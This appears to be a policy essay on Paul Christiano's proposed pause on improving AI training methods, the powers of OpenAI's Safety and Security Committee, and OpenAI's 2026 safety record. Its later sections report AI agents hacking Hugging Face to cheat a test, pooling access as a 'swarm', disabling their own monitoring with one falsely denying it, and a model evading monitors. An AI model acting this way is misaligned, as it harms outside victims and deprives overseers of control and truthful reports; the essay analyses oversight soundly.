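Christiano said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He did not say where anyone at either company stood, and he admitted that few people share his view. Mowshowitz, who called the interview an excellent speech, thinks a significant slowdown is unlikely.

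Commercial pressure is an obstacle to such a pause. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped improving their training algorithms, Google and others could keep going and win their customers. Secrets might also leak from the companies that kept going, so the pause would leave less to steal without removing the danger.

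A lab could limit its losses by making the pause conditional. Two weeks before the podcast, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving published *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), in which he proposed that a single lab stop its capability research and resume if others did not follow. The lab would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses.

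Irving also saw a problem with conditional promises. A company that promises to pause if others do has to judge whether they have. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. An unconditional decision to stop may therefore be easier to get than a conditional promise, even though it is a bigger commitment.

Irving would accept a pause that stopped only the large training runs and let small-scale research continue. Christiano's purpose requires the opposite, because many new methods come from small experiments and the lab would go on producing secrets for others to steal. But large runs are much easier to check, because they occupy huge numbers of chips for weeks. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a few hundred researchers had stopped looking for better algorithms.

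Outside evaluators could help verify a pause if they worked inside the labs, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants third parties to prepare for a pause, partly by measuring how companies divide their computing power. If most of the chips used for experiments on training methods were moved to other work, that would be reasonable evidence of a pause. This measurement would miss ideas worked out on paper, but few ideas are of much use until someone tests them.

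### Whether rivals would catch up

A pause and theft both help rivals catch up. Which helps them more depends on how likely theft is and how long the pause lasts.

Suppose that American labs lead China by nine months, that security takes six months, and that each month of the pause costs a month of lead. The labs would finish with three months of lead and good security. If they carried on instead, they would keep all nine months unless someone stole their methods, in which case they would keep almost none. The pause leaves them with the larger lead on average only if the chance of theft is above two-thirds. More generally, theft has to be more likely than

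(lead lost per month of pause × months of pause) / current lead.

The labs would probably lose less than a month of lead for each month of the pause, because they could still add chips and rivals would have fewer new ideas to copy. If they lost half a month for each month, the chance of theft would have to exceed only one-third for the pause to be worthwhile. If the security work took 12 months instead of six, that threshold would again be two-thirds. If they lost a full month of lead for each of those 12 months, the pause would use up their whole lead, however likely theft was.

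These inputs are invented, and the sum leaves out important factors. Labs that carried on might pull further ahead as AI sped up their research, which counts against a pause. But a long lead is useful mainly because it lets a lab stop when it finds a problem, and a lab can't rely on a lead that a thief could erase overnight. Christiano said there was a "good chance" that very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen if a lab tried to delay deployment for safety reasons. If he is right, a pause of about six months makes sense on these numbers, but a pause of a year or more is much harder to defend without an agreement with China.

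Such an agreement is not close. When American executives called for slower development in September, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, thinks a pause could help change China's mind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Christiano's pause is shorter and has a more limited goal, so it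 could work without China's agreement.

### Pausing now or later

Some people who accept that AI developers will have to stop at some point would rather they stopped later. More capable models are better subjects for alignment research and may be able to do much of that research. A company's staff, investors and customers may also tolerate only one long pause, and it would do more good when the danger is greatest.

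In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of the point about research in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, next year's models should teach researchers even more. The current hope, as Patel summarizes it, is that AI systems will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, and a lab that stops before then gives up some of that help.

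Christiano replied that he expected weak security to make slowing down during an intelligence explosion "very costly and painful", so a lab that planned to stop later might be unable to. He also thought risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for anyone to notice when things were starting to go wrong and respond properly.

Noticing a problem late becomes more serious as research speeds up. At the speed Christiano had described in September, a company that took a month to investigate a warning and decide what to do would make another year and a half of progress in that time.

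His case for acting now is persuasive if the pause produces better security. A more secure lab could still pause later, and would be in a better position to do so. The time would therefore not be wasted, as it might be if a lab stopped only because it was worried. But if executives agreed to a pause and then gave the security teams too little money or authority, the labs would lose goodwill and some of their lead and be as easy to steal from as before. A public commitment to pause would need security targets as well as a start date.

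Jurkovic reached a similar conclusion about timing, though his argument does not depend on theft. He thinks that without a slowdown, superintelligence is as likely as not by early 2028. In many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, he thinks avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6–12 months. He doubts that the federal government would move that fast without an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one. He therefore recommends persuading the labs directly or lobbying California's government.

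### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

Many people at the leading labs want the ability to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signers include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; and Wojciech Zaremba, who heads work on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation.

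The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that society might need to buy time, partly to develop security measures, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Christiano is asking for something close to what Gao thinks no company will do. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, took a position between them, hoping that labs would voluntarily start designing the pacing tools before the government got involved.

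In his September essay, Amodei went from wanting the option of a slowdown to wanting one. The essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. The same problem could affect a joint pause by OpenAI and Anthropic, although each could still stop on its own.

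Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on November 30, two weeks after Christiano's interview. It proposed five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

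Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström was scathing about the 14-day waits. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. On the same assumption, the waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, a serious delay if Congress enacts them in time.

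Even the longer wait would not achieve what Christiano wants, because people and older models could keep improving the training methods during it, and those methods would be as easy to steal as before. A country could adopt both plans, since Amodei is trying to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check it, and Christiano wants to stop labs from accumulating secrets that could be stolen.

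Amodei and Christiano disagree more directly about pausing. Lifland quotes Amodei as still considering a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Christiano shares the worry about authoritarian states but sees it as a reason to pause research on training methods. Amodei's objection is stronger against a general halt of many years than against a pause of several months meant to keep those states from stealing American work.

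| Proposal or decision | What would stop or wait | Who would act | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's proposal, November | Improvements to pre-training and reinforcement learning methods | AI developers | Until security is good enough, possibly 6–12 months |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet | US government, with other countries | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's pause, by August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
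| Amodei's proposed law, November | Use of a much stronger model to help build the next | US frontier developers, by law | Perhaps 60–90 days per model |
| Anthropic's own wait, November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | 14 days per model |
| Lifland's proposal, December | AI research and development | American developers | Until a deal with China, or until talks fail |

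### Where Sam Altman stands

In September, Altman and Amodei both called for AI development to slow, and OpenAI was to delay its stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. But Amodei had said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Christiano wants to halt one important kind of technical progress, so support for Amodei's proposal does not amount to support for Christiano's.

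Karpf distrusted the idea of letting the industry set its own pace, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. That suspicion applies less to Christiano's proposed pause, which would hurt the leading labs most because they have the most to gain from the next improvement in methods and their competitors would be free to continue.

Pachocki's position is closer to Christiano's than Altman's is. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, reported Pachocki's September essay as a case for slowing research. But Pachocki was warning about the near future, while Christiano says labs should already have stopped some of the work.

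OpenAI has shown that it will interrupt training when it sees a specific danger. Besides the two-week pause, it said in August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Both decisions delayed training runs so that OpenAI could improve its monitoring and containment of models, but neither required its researchers to stop looking for better training methods.

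Christiano's call conflicts with OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because improving training methods is a large part of what AI researchers do. That date was 16 months away when he spoke, and the pause he has in mind could take up as many as 12 of those months. The committee he sits on can hold back a model's release, but the work he wants to stop happens long before a model is ready for release.

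## What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that OpenAI's own safety rules would allow. A contract that OpenAI has not published determines whether the committee can also stop a training run or keep staff from using a model inside the company. Christiano is probably one of five members, so he would need other members' support for any of these actions.

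### Its formal powers

OpenAI set up the committee in 2024 to advise the board. The committee reviewed the company's safety practices for 90 days and then became an oversight committee chaired by Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Management would brief it on the safety tests of each major model. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

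The restructuring agreements of October 2025 strengthened these powers. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General that the committee could require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The committee can therefore stop a release that the rules allow if it thinks they overlooked a danger or if it doesn't trust the tests.

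Delaware's terms are almost the same. The Delaware Department of Justice described the committee as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues" and insisted that it stay with the nonprofit instead of moving to the company.

California also obtained a promise that the committee would have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The Foundation and the company were to write this right into a contract and give the attorney general a copy. The right could be much broader than a power to stop releases, since the company might need the committee's agreement before it acts.

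The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change, although it requires 21 days' notice of a change in who controls the company. But OpenAI also promised that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. Abolishing that power would breach the memorandum, and the state could sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's written consent.

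The company's certificate of incorporation allows directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. (The OpenAI Charter is a separate statement of principles.) California's memorandum extends this rule to everything committee members do in that role. If the committee orders an expensive delay, the company's directors may not oppose it on grounds of cost.

The rule restricts directors' reasons more than their decisions. A director who believes that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead could approve a risky release for the sake of the mission, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the real motive was commercial. OpenAI has also never explained publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026.

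### Training and internal use

Authority over releases does little to reduce the danger that most worries Christiano. A company that automates its own research can use a model for months without releasing it, and the model could escape control during that time.

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed that a model can cause harm even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company was testing. Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, during training. A committee ban on releasing the model would not have prevented the attack or the earlier internet access.

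The committee's oversight covers training, because its job under California's memorandum is to review safety practices in "model development and deployment". Internal use probably counts as deployment, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes "internal deployment" from "external deployment".

The memorandum is less clear on whether the committee can stop a training run. It does not limit mitigation measures to models awaiting release, so the committee could probably demand better monitoring or stronger isolation during training. But the most severe measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that halting a training run goes further than the two sides agreed.

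The approval right gives the committee a better case, because it covers safety in development as well as deployment. Starting a large training run without adequate monitoring looks like an action relating to safety. But the right has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI described in 2024 was about releases.

The contract might settle whether the committee can veto training. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording, along with the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that set out the committee's authority. Until OpenAI does, the committee's claim to a veto is reasonable but untested.

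OpenAI's decisions in 2026 do not show who holds that veto in practice. When OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, it did not mention the committee. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a new alignment evaluation that can block GPT-6 Astra and similar models from internal use, but it does not mention the committee either. Managers may have consulted the committee privately. Requiring the committee's approval at the evaluation stage would give it a clear veto over internal use.

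The committee could also try to hold OpenAI to its own rules. Not For Private Gain reads the Preparedness Framework to mean that OpenAI should stop developing a model once it reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI research. The Critical level in AI research is close to the point where Christiano expects an intelligence explosion to begin. But when OpenAI found in August that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, it paused part of the work, added safeguards and then carried on. Because the rule did not work as an automatic stop, the committee would have to be ready to enforce it.

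### Members, staff and information

The best-known critic of the committee's resources is Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and co-writes Not For Private Gain's reports. In November 2025 he counted four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. He called on OpenAI to hire people to run the committee's work, appoint more independent directors with expertise in AI safety, and be more open about how it was keeping its promises.

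The four members were Kolter, Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano makes five if they have all stayed. His appointment added a director with the expertise Whitmer wanted. With him, two members do not sit on the company's board, up from one, but they are still a minority.

Staffing does not seem to have improved. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it had no chief executive. It did not mention any new staff for the committee when it announced Christiano's appointment.

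Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in court in May that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down its oversight. But his answer suggests that he saw no need for such staff.

The shortage would be easy to fix. The company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, California's memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide. Employees on loan would know OpenAI's systems well, but their careers would depend on the company they were checking. The Foundation could afford to hire its own experts instead. In March it said it planned to spend $1 billion over the next year, and twenty experts at $1 million a year each would add 2% to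 that.

Without staff, the committee depends heavily on what managers tell it. OpenAI promised in 2024 to give it regular technical reports and regular contact with the safety and security teams. But warnings can fail to reach even the company's leaders, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. One internal team had noticed the agents' improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. The committee's part-time directors probably had not heard about it either.

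Employees can also go to the committee directly, if they feel safe doing so. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The three denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the company's norms. The letter gives only their side, but the fear could matter to the committee even if the dismissals were justified, because frightened employees are less likely to bring it bad news.

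The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. Such auditors could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff if they were free to report to it without going through management.

### Evidence that it has delayed releases

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" to a model, Not For Private Gain reported. He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

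Kolter's testimony is good evidence because he was under oath and had first-hand knowledge. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. He also described requests that the company agreed to, so the committee may never have had to use its power to compel. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept its authority, or because it has not yet asked them to give up much.

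No comparable evidence exists for the months since Christiano joined. On September 28, 19 days after his appointment, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, both presented this as OpenAI's choice rather than the committee's. Ray's explanation came from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it.

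OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That happened before Christiano arrived. The committee probably discussed both models, since management is supposed to brief it on every major release, but nobody has said publicly whether the committee changed either decision. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

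### What Christiano can do as one member

Asking for evidence is probably the most useful thing Christiano can do alone. Kolter's testimony suggests that the company waits for the committee's final review, so an unanswered question can hold up a model without a vote. Christiano has run tests of frontier models for the government, so he is well placed to ask good questions. He could ask how long a model will work inside OpenAI before anyone outside sees it, or how quickly a report of strange behavior reaches the committee.

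Christiano could be outvoted on the committee. Neither attorney general published a voting rule for it. Under Delaware's default rule, more than half the members must attend, and a majority of those present decides. If all five attend, Christiano needs two other votes, so even with Kolter's support he would have to persuade a member who also sits on the company's board. If only three attend, two votes are enough. The committee can normally act in writing without a meeting only if every member consents, so Christiano can insist on a discussion. OpenAI's bylaws could set different rules.

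A 2–2 vote among four attending members would delay a release if the company needs the committee's approval, but would let it go ahead if the committee has to order a halt. The promise of an approval right suggests that the company needs approval, but the answer is probably in the unpublished contract.

A member who loses a vote can put a dissent on the record. The dissent may still have an effect, because Delaware courts can hold directors liable for knowingly ignoring signs of serious trouble. A detailed written warning from an alignment expert would make it harder for colleagues to claim they had not known.

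Christiano could also ask the Foundation's board to replace directors of the company. If all eleven Foundation directors voted, he would need six votes, so he and Kolter would have to win over four of the nine who sit on both boards. Those nine might agree to replace one director who had misled the committee, but they would be unlikely to replace the whole company board over a disagreement about risk. A majority could also remove Christiano from the committee, since nothing in the published terms protects his seat.

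Christiano could take his concerns to an attorney general. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. California's memorandum does not guarantee such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so he might have to make contact himself, within the limits on what a director may disclose. He cannot raise his concerns through his government job, because he has recused himself there from everything to do with OpenAI.

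An attorney general could help most if OpenAI broke a promise, for example by releasing a model the committee had halted. The attorney general would find it much harder to act against a release the committee had properly approved, however dangerous Christiano thought it was. A lawsuit could also take longer than the six to 12 months in which he sees meaningful risk, unless a judge granted an emergency order.

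Finally, he could resign. He would lose his vote and his access, but his departure would leave Kolter as the sole director serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI would then be breaking its promise to both attorneys general until it found a replacement, so a threat to resign carries some weight.

### How his proposed stop could become policy

OpenAI's management could adopt as policy Christiano's call for labs to stop improving their training methods, or the committee could try to impose it.

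| Step | Who decides | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops voluntarily | Altman and the research leaders | Altman or the company's board |
| The committee considers requiring a stop | Kolter and the other members | A majority of the committee |
| The committee orders it | A majority of the committee | Any three of the five members |
| The company accepts the order | Management and the company's board | Either, by arguing that research is outside the committee's authority |
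| The Foundation enforces the order | The Foundation's board | Any six of its eleven directors |
| A state enforces the order | An attorney general, then a court | Either |

The voluntary route is much quicker. It needs no ruling on what the contract means, and OpenAI's researchers would be more likely to cooperate. But Altman has not endorsed anything this strict.

The committee is more likely to have authority over Christiano's proposal than over a general slowdown, because his reason for it is the theft of training methods. Protecting OpenAI's secrets is plainly a security matter. If the stop he proposes also counts as a security matter, the company's directors cannot reject it on the grounds that OpenAI would lose customers. They could still reject it if they believed a less careful competitor would take the lead and harm the mission.

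OpenAI could reply that it should respond to weak security by strengthening it, and that nothing in the agreements lets the committee tell scientists which problems to study. This objection is serious, because requiring OpenAI to protect its training methods fits the committee's role much better than banning it from improving them.

The committee could get part of what Christiano wants by refusing to approve the next release until OpenAI had protected its training methods to an agreed standard, which is certainly within its power. This would give the company a strong commercial reason to do the security work quickly. But OpenAI could keep using the unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is where Christiano thinks the danger lies. The committee would also need experts to check that OpenAI had met the standard.

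### Whether the committee is a real check

There is a good case that the committee's power is real. Two states can enforce its powers, its members are supposed to ignore profit when they use them, and the company has accepted its delays. Whitmer thinks the terms give the committee real power. In 2025 he had told Obsolete, for *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, that the power to hire and fire directors was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit used to have. The attorneys general later won the mission-only rule and written powers for the committee, which answer part of his complaint. Not For Private Gain called the final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, although it still thought the restructuring betrayed the charitable mission.

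Whitmer's main worry is whether the members have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars. Three of the five also help run the company that would lose the money. D'Angelo also has a business tie to OpenAI because Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major customer. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent and got no reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

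The board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 supports both views. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who voted to remove him, so at least one committee member has been willing to defy OpenAI's chief executive. But although the four had the legal power to fire Altman, he was back within days, and all of them except D'Angelo lost their board seats. According to Obsolete, Altman's threat to rebuild OpenAI at Microsoft, with the support of about 90% of the staff, probably played a pivotal part. A committee that tried to stop popular and profitable research could meet the same resistance.

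Shareholders might push the other way. Under Delaware law, holders of at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for neglecting their duty to balance profit with its public mission. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, 2% of OpenAI was worth about $17 billion, so few investors could bring a case. After a stock market listing, $2 million in shares would be enough. Whitmer thinks the mission-only rule gives such a suit a better chance than before. But as of 2025, according to Obsolete, no court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission.

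The committee can probably delay a model when its members agree that the safety evidence is poor. It has done so before, and a delay of a few weeks costs the company relatively little. Pausing improvements to training methods for six to 12 months would cost far more and depend on a disputed reading of a secret contract. For such a pause, Christiano would need the support of people who also sit on the company's board, and probably of Altman.

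## OpenAI's incidents, releases and safety changes in 2026

In his statement on joining the board on September 9, Christiano asked people to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI did poorly by that standard over the summer. Since he joined, it has published more about its failures and says it monitors its training more closely. It has also released a more capable model that, in some tests, is better at evading that monitoring.

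Outsiders can verify when OpenAI releases a model, whether its agents broke into someone else's computers, and what a government body found when it tested a model. But for what happens inside the company, they depend on OpenAI's own account or on investigators it chose to let in.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had tried to keep them off the internet, but their agents got online, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public collection. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

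The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it was not enough and kept hacking, which gained them nothing.

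Christiano treats the incident as a small-scale illustration of a takeover, and parts of it resemble one. Agents that should have worked alone pooled their discoveries and divided the work. Some called themselves a "swarm", and some dropped their own tasks to collect access and passwords that the group might find useful. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group carried on. The agents' original purpose was only to pass a test, but collecting access for later use is closer than ordinary cheating to the ambitions that most worry Christiano. The big difference from a takeover is that OpenAI could still stop the test runs once it noticed.

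Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until July 19, more than a week after the agents had entered those systems. The company connected the two events the next day and admitted its involvement on July 21. Altman called the breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

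Other AI executives wanted more details about the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions two days after the admission. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", and promised a technical report.

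The report came out on August 26, alongside a separate one by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior reasoning*, OpenAI had planned to give the outside investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to see more data and run more experiments. The extra visits make their report more credible, but OpenAI still decided what they could see.

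OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and it locked away the model mainly responsible.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

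The delay is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI had already published a long report on the Hugging Face incident by the time Australia heard about the breach. Either OpenAI took months to discover that its agent had entered a government system, which suggests weak monitoring, or it knew and didn't tell the victim. In both incidents, the victim could not rely on OpenAI to warn it promptly.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

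By then OpenAI was preparing a stronger model, Astra. In August it announced in *Responding next frontier critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. Earlier models had only reached High. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Besides pausing some training for two weeks, OpenAI extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, used tools. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated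 that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, a substantial amount and some evidence that OpenAI was serious.

One large training run restarted on August 28, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations. The release came six days before Christiano's appointment and 27 days after OpenAI concluded that the model might be at the Critical level. Axios reported that the model's training run was OpenAI's largest so far, that it used more than 100,000 chips, and that for the first time other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

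OpenAI said Astra was much better than its predecessor at staying within the limits people set for it, but harder to monitor. The model has more control over the reasoning it writes out, and it could sometimes evade the monitors in tests designed to provoke it. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, called this "an important decrease in monitorability". The Stack's *OpenAI Astra monitor warning* also quotes Carroll's call for developers to agree on shared limits so that they do not compete by releasing ever less monitorable models.

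In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz described OpenAI's two findings as a scary combination: the model misbehaves less often, but it has become better at hiding misbehavior. If a model is better at hiding misbehavior, a fall in observed misbehavior is weaker evidence that it has improved, so the first finding cannot simply offset the second.

On September 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's claim that Astra respects limits better could still be true of most situations, since the institute looked at one serious kind of violation. But this kind resembles what happened in July, so the result deserves more weight than an average over many milder tests.

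### Misbehavior disclosed after Christiano joined

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the total is little evidence of how OpenAI's models have behaved since Christiano joined.

Publishing the cases was an improvement, because outsiders can't judge failures they never hear about. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when. Publishing 19 cases could mean that OpenAI's agents rarely misbehave or that the company rarely catches them. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran and how thoroughly it searched for misbehavior.

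Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported OpenAI's view that this behavior could be "benign", caused by agents being too persistent with their tasks. The company admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

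OpenAI's innocent explanation is plausible for the tampering, since an agent that keeps removing obstacles to its task might remove a monitor as readily as it would a software bug. It explains the denial less well, because the denial didn't help finish the task. The denial fits Christiano's account of models that learn to hide misbehavior, but a single false denial is weak evidence, and models also make false statements about their work by mistake.

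On September 29, OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more opportunities to misbehave than one that answers a single request, so even a low rate of misbehavior can produce many incidents.

### Monitoring and outside testing

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published on October 22 by two researchers from METR and Redwood, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers reviewed the system as it stood on July 21, seven weeks before Christiano joined, and did not assess the improvements OpenAI was already making. OpenAI gave them unusually deep access, including to its internal code and about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

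OpenAI has since said that it fixed every gap affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). Outsiders have good evidence that the July system was flawed, but until a second visit by METR settles the question, they have to rely on OpenAI's word that the current system is better.

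A week later OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is probably the most useful change of the autumn, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had begun misbehaving during training. But OpenAI had already announced most of it on August 18, in a rule that also covered somewhat weaker models when they used tools.

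On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, like those regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and published early guidelines.

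A requirement like this would suit Christiano's standard well, but only if OpenAI let outside experts read the written arguments and look for holes in them. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules, so it was describing good practice rather than promising to stop a run that lacked a safety case.

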